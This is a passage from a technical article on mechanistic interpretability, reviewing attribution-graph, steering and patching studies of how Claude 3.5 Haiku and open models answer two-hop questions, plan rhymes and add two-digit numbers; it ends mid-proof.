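Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it assigns a probability of 98 per cent. A person working this out would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, so researchers call it a two-hop question. Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, is the bridge entity that connects the two facts.

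A right answer does not show that the model took both steps. Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts, so the model might have memorised that a sentence about Dallas and a capital ends in "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to check, and found both the two-step path and a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

### The paths in the graph

The simplified graph has six supernodes. "Dallas", "state" and "capital" correspond to words in the prompt, while "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" do not. They connect as follows:

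1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
2. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities in general.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the logit for "Austin". They do this partly directly and partly by activating "say Austin".
4. "Dallas" also has an edge straight to "say Austin", which bypasses Texas.

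The last edge is the shortcut that a memorised association would produce, and it exists alongside the two-step route. It may be less direct than it looks, because a CLT can collapse several of the model's steps into one.

The labels cover varied features. The "Texas" group contains features for various Texas-related topics, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. One "capital" feature also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. One "say a capital" feature most strongly promotes a set of seemingly unrelated tokens. Lindsey and colleagues included it because it often activates just before the name of a country's capital.

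The most debatable label is "say Austin", given to a feature that activates on landmarks in central Texas. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" labels the feature by its effect, since "Austin" is the token it promotes most. Someone labelling it by the texts that activate it might have grouped it with the "Texas" features, which would move it from the answer to the intermediate step.

### Suppressing one group at a time

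To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set the features of one group at a time to −2 times their normal activation in the original model. Three of these experiments bear directly on the two-step route:

- **Suppressing "Dallas"** weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named the capitals of other states, with Albany at 34 per cent and Sacramento at 33.
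- **Suppressing "capital"** weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- **Suppressing "say a capital"** made the model continue with something other than a capital. Its most likely answer was "Texas".

Constrained patching guarantees some of the changes in the features, so the changes in the output are better evidence than they are. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, the model still produced a state capital, but no longer specifically that of Texas. With the "say a capital" features suppressed, it produced the state instead of its capital. If the model had only a memorised link from the whole sentence to "Austin", suppressing one group of features would be unlikely to disrupt one half of the question and leave the other intact.

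### Swapping Texas for another place

Suppressing the "Texas" features can show that they matter, but replacing them with features for another state is a stricter test. If the model uses the "Texas" features to look up a capital, the replacement should make it output the other state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, which gave them a group of "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they set the "Texas" features to −2 times their activation and switched on the "California" features. The model's output was "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with features from prompts about four other cities.

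| City in the other prompt | Features swapped in | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Swapping in the three places that are not US states required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt, which is about a state. The CLT may also have captured less of what the model represents about these places, but five swaps are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

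The swaps show that the model has an intermediate step that later computation can use. When the "Texas" features were replaced with those for another place, the model could output that place's capital, even for the Byzantine Empire. The place features do not seem to be enough on their own to produce a capital. When the "say a capital" features were suppressed and the "Texas" features remained, the model output "Texas" rather than "Austin". This counts against the possibility that the "California" features promote "Sacramento" by themselves, without the "capital" part of the question.

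How much of the original 98 per cent came through the shortcut remains unknown, because the swaps did not isolate its effect. They left the "Dallas" features unsuppressed, so the direct edge to "say Austin" was presumably still active but outweighed. But a negative "Texas" activation pushes against "Austin" harder than removing Texas would, so it could have cancelled the shortcut's effect too.

These results also don't show that the model usually recalls facts this way. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Dallas is also an easy case, because its location in Texas is one of the best-known facts about the city.

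### The same result in an open model

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. Hanna and colleagues used *circuit-tracer* to reproduce the case on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a CLT of 2.5 million features. The graph again contained "Texas" features, which were active on the word "Dallas", and the graph for the Oakland prompt contained a corresponding group of "California" features.

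The swap multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and the "California" activations by 10, with the intervention constrained to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, while "Sacramento" led with 30 per cent, followed by "San" with 11. This required a stronger intervention than the California swap in Claude and gave a less decisive result. "San" is probably the start of a name such as San Francisco, which suggests that the "California" features also promote Californian places other than the capital.

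Two of the four authors had worked on the Claude studies, so this check on a different model is not a fully independent replication. Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, from five organisations, report in a joint review that these versions reproduced many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. They describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", meaning records of a single run. A trace can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it cannot directly show how the model stores facts in general.

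Comparing prompts gives some idea of which parts of a circuit are reusable. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), whose test cases include Dallas and Oakland, found that when one entity was swapped for another, 64 per cent of early-layer features transferred, at an average depth of layer 6.3. The features that promote a particular answer were more specialised and came later, at layer 16.4 on average.

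### Finding the circuit in raw neurons

All these graphs depend on a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be just as small. Researchers had used learned features because they believed neuron circuits would be too large and too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the apparent size of neuron circuits to two choices in earlier work.

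One change was to measure an MLP layer's neuron activations instead of its output. The layer computes these activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to get the output. Earlier comparisons used the individual coordinates of the output, which have no special meaning because the matrix has already mixed the neurons together. The activations are more promising units because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Switching to them made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

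The other was how researchers scored each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, which takes many passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which works much like the local replacement model but keeps the neurons and freezes the nonlinear part of each. It needs only one backward pass.

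RelP needs a correction in models such as Llama, whose neurons multiply two functions of the input x together:

h(x) = s (g · x)(u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two weight vectors, and s is the frozen nonlinear factor. To attribute h to its input, the method multiplies the gradient by x:

s (u · x)(g · x) + s (g · x)(u · x) = 2h(x)

The result is twice the neuron's actual activation, so the attribution along a path would double at every MLP layer it passed through. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these multiplications.

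#### How small the circuits are

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is", and harder examples put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They gave each circuit two scores, both based on the difference between the logits of the two verb forms:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of the difference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average. It should be 1.
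- **Completeness** is the share that remains when the circuit's own neurons are set to their averages instead. It should be 0. This is a simpler test than the one of the same name in the GPT-2 study.

With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect and matched those of circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reproduce their own input instead of an MLP layer's output. The comparison did not include CLTs, so it does not show that neurons match them. The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

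#### The Dallas question in Llama

Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions in the style of "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" for the chat version of the same model. On the Dallas question, they kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely answers, except for 12 that were active on everything, which left 257. A language model had earlier written descriptions of the neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups.

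The groups were the same six as in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers call this striking, given the different model and units, but it is less surprising than it sounds because they knew the six categories beforehand and hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons.

The interventions are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions, and adjusting it alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. The neuron did the same job for many cities, which a graph for one prompt cannot show.

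Researchers do not need a transcoder to find the Texas step, at least in Llama. Using neurons avoids both the training and the reconstruction error. The remaining argument for transcoders is that their features may be easier to interpret. One of the two "Dallas" neurons in this circuit responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also note that the original work on Claude did not report the obvious comparison, using the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features. Until someone does that on the same prompts, it is hard to say how much easier the transcoder makes the circuit to interpret.

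### Two-hop questions beyond Dallas

Other researchers have studied two-hop recall through models' behavior, by asking them to answer without writing out any steps. They call this latent reasoning, in contrast to written chain of thought. The main difficulty is ruling out shortcuts that let a model reach the answer without the intermediate step.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly by guessing a common answer, or because it has seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same text. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The Dallas prompt would almost certainly fail that filter, so a correct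 answer is little evidence that Claude identified Texas as an intermediate step. The interventions in Claude are useful because they test for that step.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a made-up city. For 450 cases, the training data also included two-hop questions and answers. The models then had to answer two-hop questions about 243 other cases for which they had seen only the separate facts.

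The models did well when they could write out the steps, but when they had to answer at once, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though they recalled the separate facts perfectly. One possible reason is that the facts were stored in the wrong order. A transformer runs through its layers once per token, so it can only use "Hay" to look up "Showing" if the second fact is stored in a later layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed.

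Models did better when one of the facts was real. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for example, they could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. They also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but that the experimental set-up can easily produce both false successes and false failures.

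Smaller models can fail at two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year. Only the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. On the one-hop version without that text, every model scored at least 99.1 per cent.

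A model may retrieve the bridge entity without using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the higher layers often did not use a correctly retrieved bridge. Without the swaps, finding "Texas" features in Claude would therefore have been weak evidence that the model used them to reach its answer.

The steps can also occur in a different order than the Dallas graph suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) inserted a model's internal state into another prompt to see which entity could be decoded there. For two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the answer became decodable at the last token around layer 10 on average, and the bridge entity (here "Texas") only around layer 12. At the last token of the subject (here "Dallas"), the bridge became decodable first, around layer 5, which fits the location of the "Texas" features in Gemma. However,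 decoding an entity does not show that the model uses it, and an early answer could come from a shortcut.

Newer models are much better at combining facts they learned in ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The questions were meant to make memorised answers unlikely and to ensure that guessing would score below 5 per cent.

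| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt obtained the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by adding filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more tokens to compute over but no new information. Without the filler, Opus 4 scored 17 per cent on two hops and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so there is also a small chance that it used hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance on four hops.

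Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 per cent when the questions used better-known facts. Greenblatt tried to leave out questions whose first step is so familiar that the model hardly has to look anything up, such as "17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. "The state containing Dallas" may well be that familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model behind the Dallas graph, scored very low on Greenblatt's two-hop questions.

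## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

The Dallas question takes only one more word to complete, but a rhyming couplet takes a whole line, and its last word has to make sense and rhyme with the line before. A model that writes one token at a time could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing a rhyming word first and then writing a line that leads to it. Improvising is simpler, but it can produce a line that no rhyming word can sensibly finish.

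Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They concluded from a graph and a series of interventions that the model had planned "rabbit" before it wrote "His". Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open models, and most found something different.

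### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

If the model had improvised, features for the sound of "grab it" and features for the meaning of the line would have come together at the last position and jointly promoted "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found an important group of features somewhere else, on the newline token between the two lines. The path runs as follows:

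1. Features on the token "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline.
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features feed into features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

The candidate features seem to be ordinary word features. A similar feature for "green", from another poem, responds to that word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. Such a feature suggests planning here because it is active a whole line before the word appears.

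To find out where these features matter, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and switched on "green" one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model towards saying "green", switching it on near the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also includes a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active there and promoted features that respond just before phrases such as "like a". When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model wrote lines with a different structure and a different rhyme, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

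In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line makes sense, but the injected word overrode the rhyme. One of the successes shown in the paper ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature also carries some of the word's meaning.

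The 25 poems show only that planned-word features can control a line. The evidence that the model normally uses them to write one comes from the carrot graph and the suppression experiments. Lindsey and colleagues found these features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model does not always plan.

### Forward and backward planning

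It is often possible to predict a model's later words from its activations, but this does not show that it plans. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable and needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore define planning by its effects. For an input of n tokens, they set two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation causes the model to output a particular token or concept t at position n + k, where k > 1.
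- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits t.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from outputting "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model can predict "is" without representing which city comes next. The carrot couplet meets the conditions for both, since the "rabbit" features affected the last word and the comparison that leads up to it.

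The first published test of the same prompt on an open model found no planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) ran it on Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that promoted a later word. Suppressing that feature at an earlier token also had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word. No feature met all the conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the end, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

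Nainani and colleagues did find planning in code that Gemma wrote, using the same test. In one program that sorts a list by the second item of each entry, the model wrote a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that it would need eight tokens later. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead. The couplet therefore did not fail the test merely because the test is impossible to pass.

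### Where researchers can change the rhyme

The largest survey covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, did without transcoders and used a steering vector, a direction that the researcher adds to the residual stream. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and computed

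s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme)

They then added s at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and sampled 1,000 second lines for each pair of rhymes. One first line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" when unsteered and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

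Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues also stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the newline, the last word, or both. The model could still rhyme when they blocked either one alone, but failed when they blocked both.

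Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked separately whether the newline contains information about the rhyme and whether the model uses it. To answer the first question, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the rhyming word from an activation, on 1,000 couplets and used 200 more for validation. In every size of Gemma-3, and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3 the advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

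To answer the second question, they patched activations between prompts with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". This table shows the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced one token's state at every layer, for four of their 14 models.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
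| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, replacing the newline changed at most 7 per cent of the rhymes. A newline can therefore contain the rhyme without the model relying on it. This may be because the newline attends to the word just before it and picks up information that the model doesn't use later.

Gemma-3-27B is the exception, because around layer 30 its rhyme information moves from the last word to the newline. From then on, the newline is the place to intervene. Replacing the newline's activation at layer 33 alone changed 63 per cent of rhymes, with a wide confidence interval of 48 to 78 because there were only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui used path patching, the technique from the GPT-2 name study, to trace the transfer to five attention heads, giving the most detailed account so far of a newline mechanism like Haiku's. Patching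 just those five heads at the newline changed 57 per cent of rhymes.

### Steering the newline in small models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Haiku position test with open CLTs on models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The test covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, some of which differed only in the rhyme. Without attribution graphs for these CLTs, Jacopin used decoder vectors to look for features that promote words with a given rhyme.

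In the first experiment, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, injected one for another word, and repeated this at every token. In six of seven pairings, the intervention worked only at the final token, and in the seventh it worked only at the token before that. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two pairings, where the injected word's probability reached 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In a wider check of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, the effect was detectable in 247, always at the final token.

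This alone is weak evidence about planning. A feature that promotes "around" should have its largest effect just before the next word, and random features also had their largest effects there. The prompts were also missing only one word, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off after the third line, steered at the newline there and let the model write the whole fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines across all conditions.

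The steering strongly affected the start of the line, but the effect did not last to the end. In one Gemma pairing, the injected "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about," which still ends on the poem's own rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose slightly, from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these repeated the injected word. Among lines that did not contain "around", the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 to zero.

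A feature-based test can fail because the researcher chose the wrong features. Jacopin's last experiment avoids that problem by replacing the newline's entire state at every layer. The replacement came from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Gemma 2 2B then used the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two newline states were measurably different, so they did contain information about the preceding word, but changing that information did not change the rhyme. Ma and Rui had found the same in the smaller Gemma-3 models.

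Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, and says that the results reveal nothing about Haiku itself. By Jacopin's estimate, Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the study, so size alone might explain the difference. There are other limits as well:

- Choosing features by their decoders favours features that act just before the output, and would miss a plan in a more abstract form.
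- The features that Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the token where steering worked. The experiment therefore pushed the model away from a word without removing any active plan for it.
- The small models rhyme poorly, which left only one to four usable prompts for each pairing in the whole-line test.
- The whole-line test could not detect effects below about 1 to 6 per cent, depending on the pairing. The replacement test could detect 1.4 per cent, but only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough to take it.

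### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

Changing the last word shows only forward planning. To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and hid the first line. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to follow a line ending in "brick". If the model had prepared for an "-ick" word, it should produce one again more often than chance, even without seeing "brick". All 23 models did so. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

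That is evidence that the words in between help produce the rhyme, though perhaps only the last few of them do. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry the rhyme information forward. In four sample couplets, patching these heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect on the model's choice of continuation. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but the information they carried usually mattered only towards the end of the second.

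Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They used transcoder graphs to study five models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the five models could not recall a known couplet. The largest of the five rhymed about 60 per cent of the time.

In the larger models, the graphs show a procedure with little planning in it:

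1. The model writes most of the second line without using the rhyme.
2. Near the end, features that recognise an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line.
3. The attention heads bring over features for the rhyme, which promote a matching word.

The interventions fit this account. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for an approaching line ending, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. When they suppressed those features, the same models rhymed on less than 20 per cent of the couplets they had previously completed correctly.

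To test for planning, researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 at the end of the first line and added features for another rhyme at 7 times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

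But the changed words did not seem to help the model reach the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the model finish each line while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both sets. When they did not steer it, the model still ended the previously steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

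The two groups' findings may conflict less than they seem to, since Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still get the rhyme from it whatever the second line said. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, which left the second line as the only clue. Their test can detect weak preparation for the rhyme that the other test would miss, while the Qwen result suggests that this preparation is too weak to matter much when the first line is available.

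Qwen-3 does plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant", and these help it choose "an" over "a". Some couplet graphs also contain a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen steered the models with such features in the middle of children's stories. Even in the largest model, only 10 per cent of the results were coherent, contained the word the feature represents and adapted the context to suit it.

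### Why the results differ

The studies made different changes at different places, as the table shows.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for planned words | Not stated | Works only at the newline |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Average direction for a rhyme | 1.5 | Works at the last word in all, strongly at the newline in two sizes of Gemma |
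| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Features for rhyme sounds | −3 and 7 | Changes the rhyme in larger models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Whole state at a token | None needed | Works at the last word in most, at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B–2.6B | Features that promote a word, or the whole newline state | 0.5 to 100 for features | Works next to the output, newline has no effect on the rhyme |

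Model size explains part of the pattern. Within the Qwen family, steering changes the rhyme more reliably in larger models, and in Gemma-3 the newline matters only in the largest model. But Llama-3.1-70B does not use its newline, although the much smaller Gemma2 9B does. Something about a family's architecture or training must also matter, but none of the studies identifies what.

The choice of features alone can decide the result. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a finished line, which leads to features that mattered earlier. Jacopin started from features that promote a word, which tend to act just before that word. Ma and Rui changed 59 per cent of the rhymes in a 1-billion-parameter Llama by replacing the model's state at the last word of the first line. But in a Llama of the same size, Jacopin's features had no effect on the rhyme at any position that early.

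The Haiku position test has a related gap, since it did not include changing the rhyme itself at "it", where the path in the graph begins. The test applied features for particular words at different tokens, and these worked only at the newline. Haiku might well respond to a change of rhyme at "it" as the open models do. If so, it would differ from them in having an extra step at the newline.

Steering strength is harder to compare because, as Jacopin points out, Lindsey and colleagues gave no numerical value for it. They also did not report how probable the injected words were beforehand. Both figures matter for repeating the experiment. In Jacopin's seven pairings, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one pairing, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, although the final probability was still below 1 per cent. Even a stated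 strength may not carry over between models. Jacopin found that steering vectors of the kind Maar and colleagues used had a length of 4 in one model and 116 in another, so multiplying both by 1.5 produces interventions of very different sizes.

The papers also use the word "planning" for different things. Maar and colleagues count a representation of the rhyme sound as planning, and conclude that planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Ma and Rui describe much the same behaviour at the last word as conditioning on the rhyme word, and look for a separate planning site at the newline. A model that only looked back at "grab it" when producing the rhyme would also respond to steering at the last word, so the claim that a model plans ahead for a sound is weak, and much weaker than the claim that it chooses "rabbit" in advance. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer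 between the single words "light" and "night", they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

### What the evidence supports for Claude and for other models

The carrot couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans both forward and backward. Features for a specific word were active before the line began, and suppressing them changed both the line's ending and the words leading up to it. It is unknown how often Haiku writes this way, since planned-word features were found in only about half of the poems.

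Anthropic has since found something similar in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, without using a CLT. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the newline of the carrot couplet, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and used the difference between the two activations to steer Opus 4.6 at the newline.

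"Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can also contain invented details, so the change in the output is stronger evidence than their wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer. Even so, the result makes it less likely that the newline effect in Haiku came from the CLT.

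The evidence supports a weaker claim about language models in general. In models with about 1 billion parameters or more, information at the end of the first line influences the rhyme of the second, and the words just before the rhyme often make that rhyme easier to reach. The two Gemma models also pass this information through the newline. None of the four studies from 2026 found the whole Haiku result in an open model, where features for a particular word are active at the newline and shape the rest of the line.

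This makes the couplet harder to use as a teaching example than the Dallas question. A student with a small open model can find the "Texas" features and swap them for "California". With the carrot prompt, the same student will probably find that the model improvises. Jacopin leaves open how large a model has to be before the full result appears. Gemma-3-27B is an obvious model to test next, since its newline already affects the rhyme.

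## Adding 36 and 59

To find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95", Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They included the prefix "calc:" because their 18-layer research model adds much better with it. Haiku doesn't need the prefix and gets all 10,000 sums right. Such a complete test isn't possible for a "rabbit" feature, which researchers have to judge from a sample of texts because they can't list every couplet that Claude might write.

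The attribution graph shows that Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit in parallel, then combines the two. People who learned addition at school would instead add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

### Operand plots

An operand plot is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, one for each prompt of the form "a + b =". The colour of a square shows how active a feature is at the equals sign of that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues took the idea from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which used such grids for single neurons.

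The pattern on the grid shows what the feature responds to. The table gives idealised versions of the main patterns, where an underscore stands for any digits and ~ means "about".

| Feature | Active when | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| add _9 | One particular number ends in 9 | Parallel lines, ten squares apart |
| _6 + _9 | The last digits are 6 and 9 | Regularly spaced dots |
| sum = _5 | The sum ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, ten squares apart |
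| sum ~92 | The sum is near 92 | One broad diagonal band |
| sum = _95 | The sum is 95 or 195 | Two thin diagonals |

The plot shows the feature's activation on every possible prompt of this kind, so it describes the feature completely for these prompts. A "Texas" feature has no such plot, because nobody can list all the texts in which Texas might matter. An addition feature may also do other things in other kinds of text, which the plot would not show.

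### The routes to 95

The route to the last digit runs as follows:

1. Features on the two numbers pick out their last digits, 6 and 9.
2. On the equals sign, these digits activate a "_6 + _9" feature. Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table.
3. The lookup feature activates "sum = _5".

The route that computes the approximate sum has the same three stages. Features for numbers of about 30 and about 59 activate a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a "sum ~92" feature. A third route has intermediate precision. The results combine in "sum = _95" features and in the output, and almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers.

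The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so it is close enough to select 95. Estimating the whole sum also makes carrying unnecessary. In the written method, the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 has to go into the tens column, but the estimate already includes it.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues prove that a "sum = 5" feature cannot work by reading the two numbers directly, without a lookup feature in between.

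A feature's pre-activation is a sum of inputs. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, part of this sum depends only on the first number, part depends only on the second, and the rest is constant:

h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

Now take two sums that equal 5, namely 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and swap their second numbers to get 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The same terms appear on both sides:

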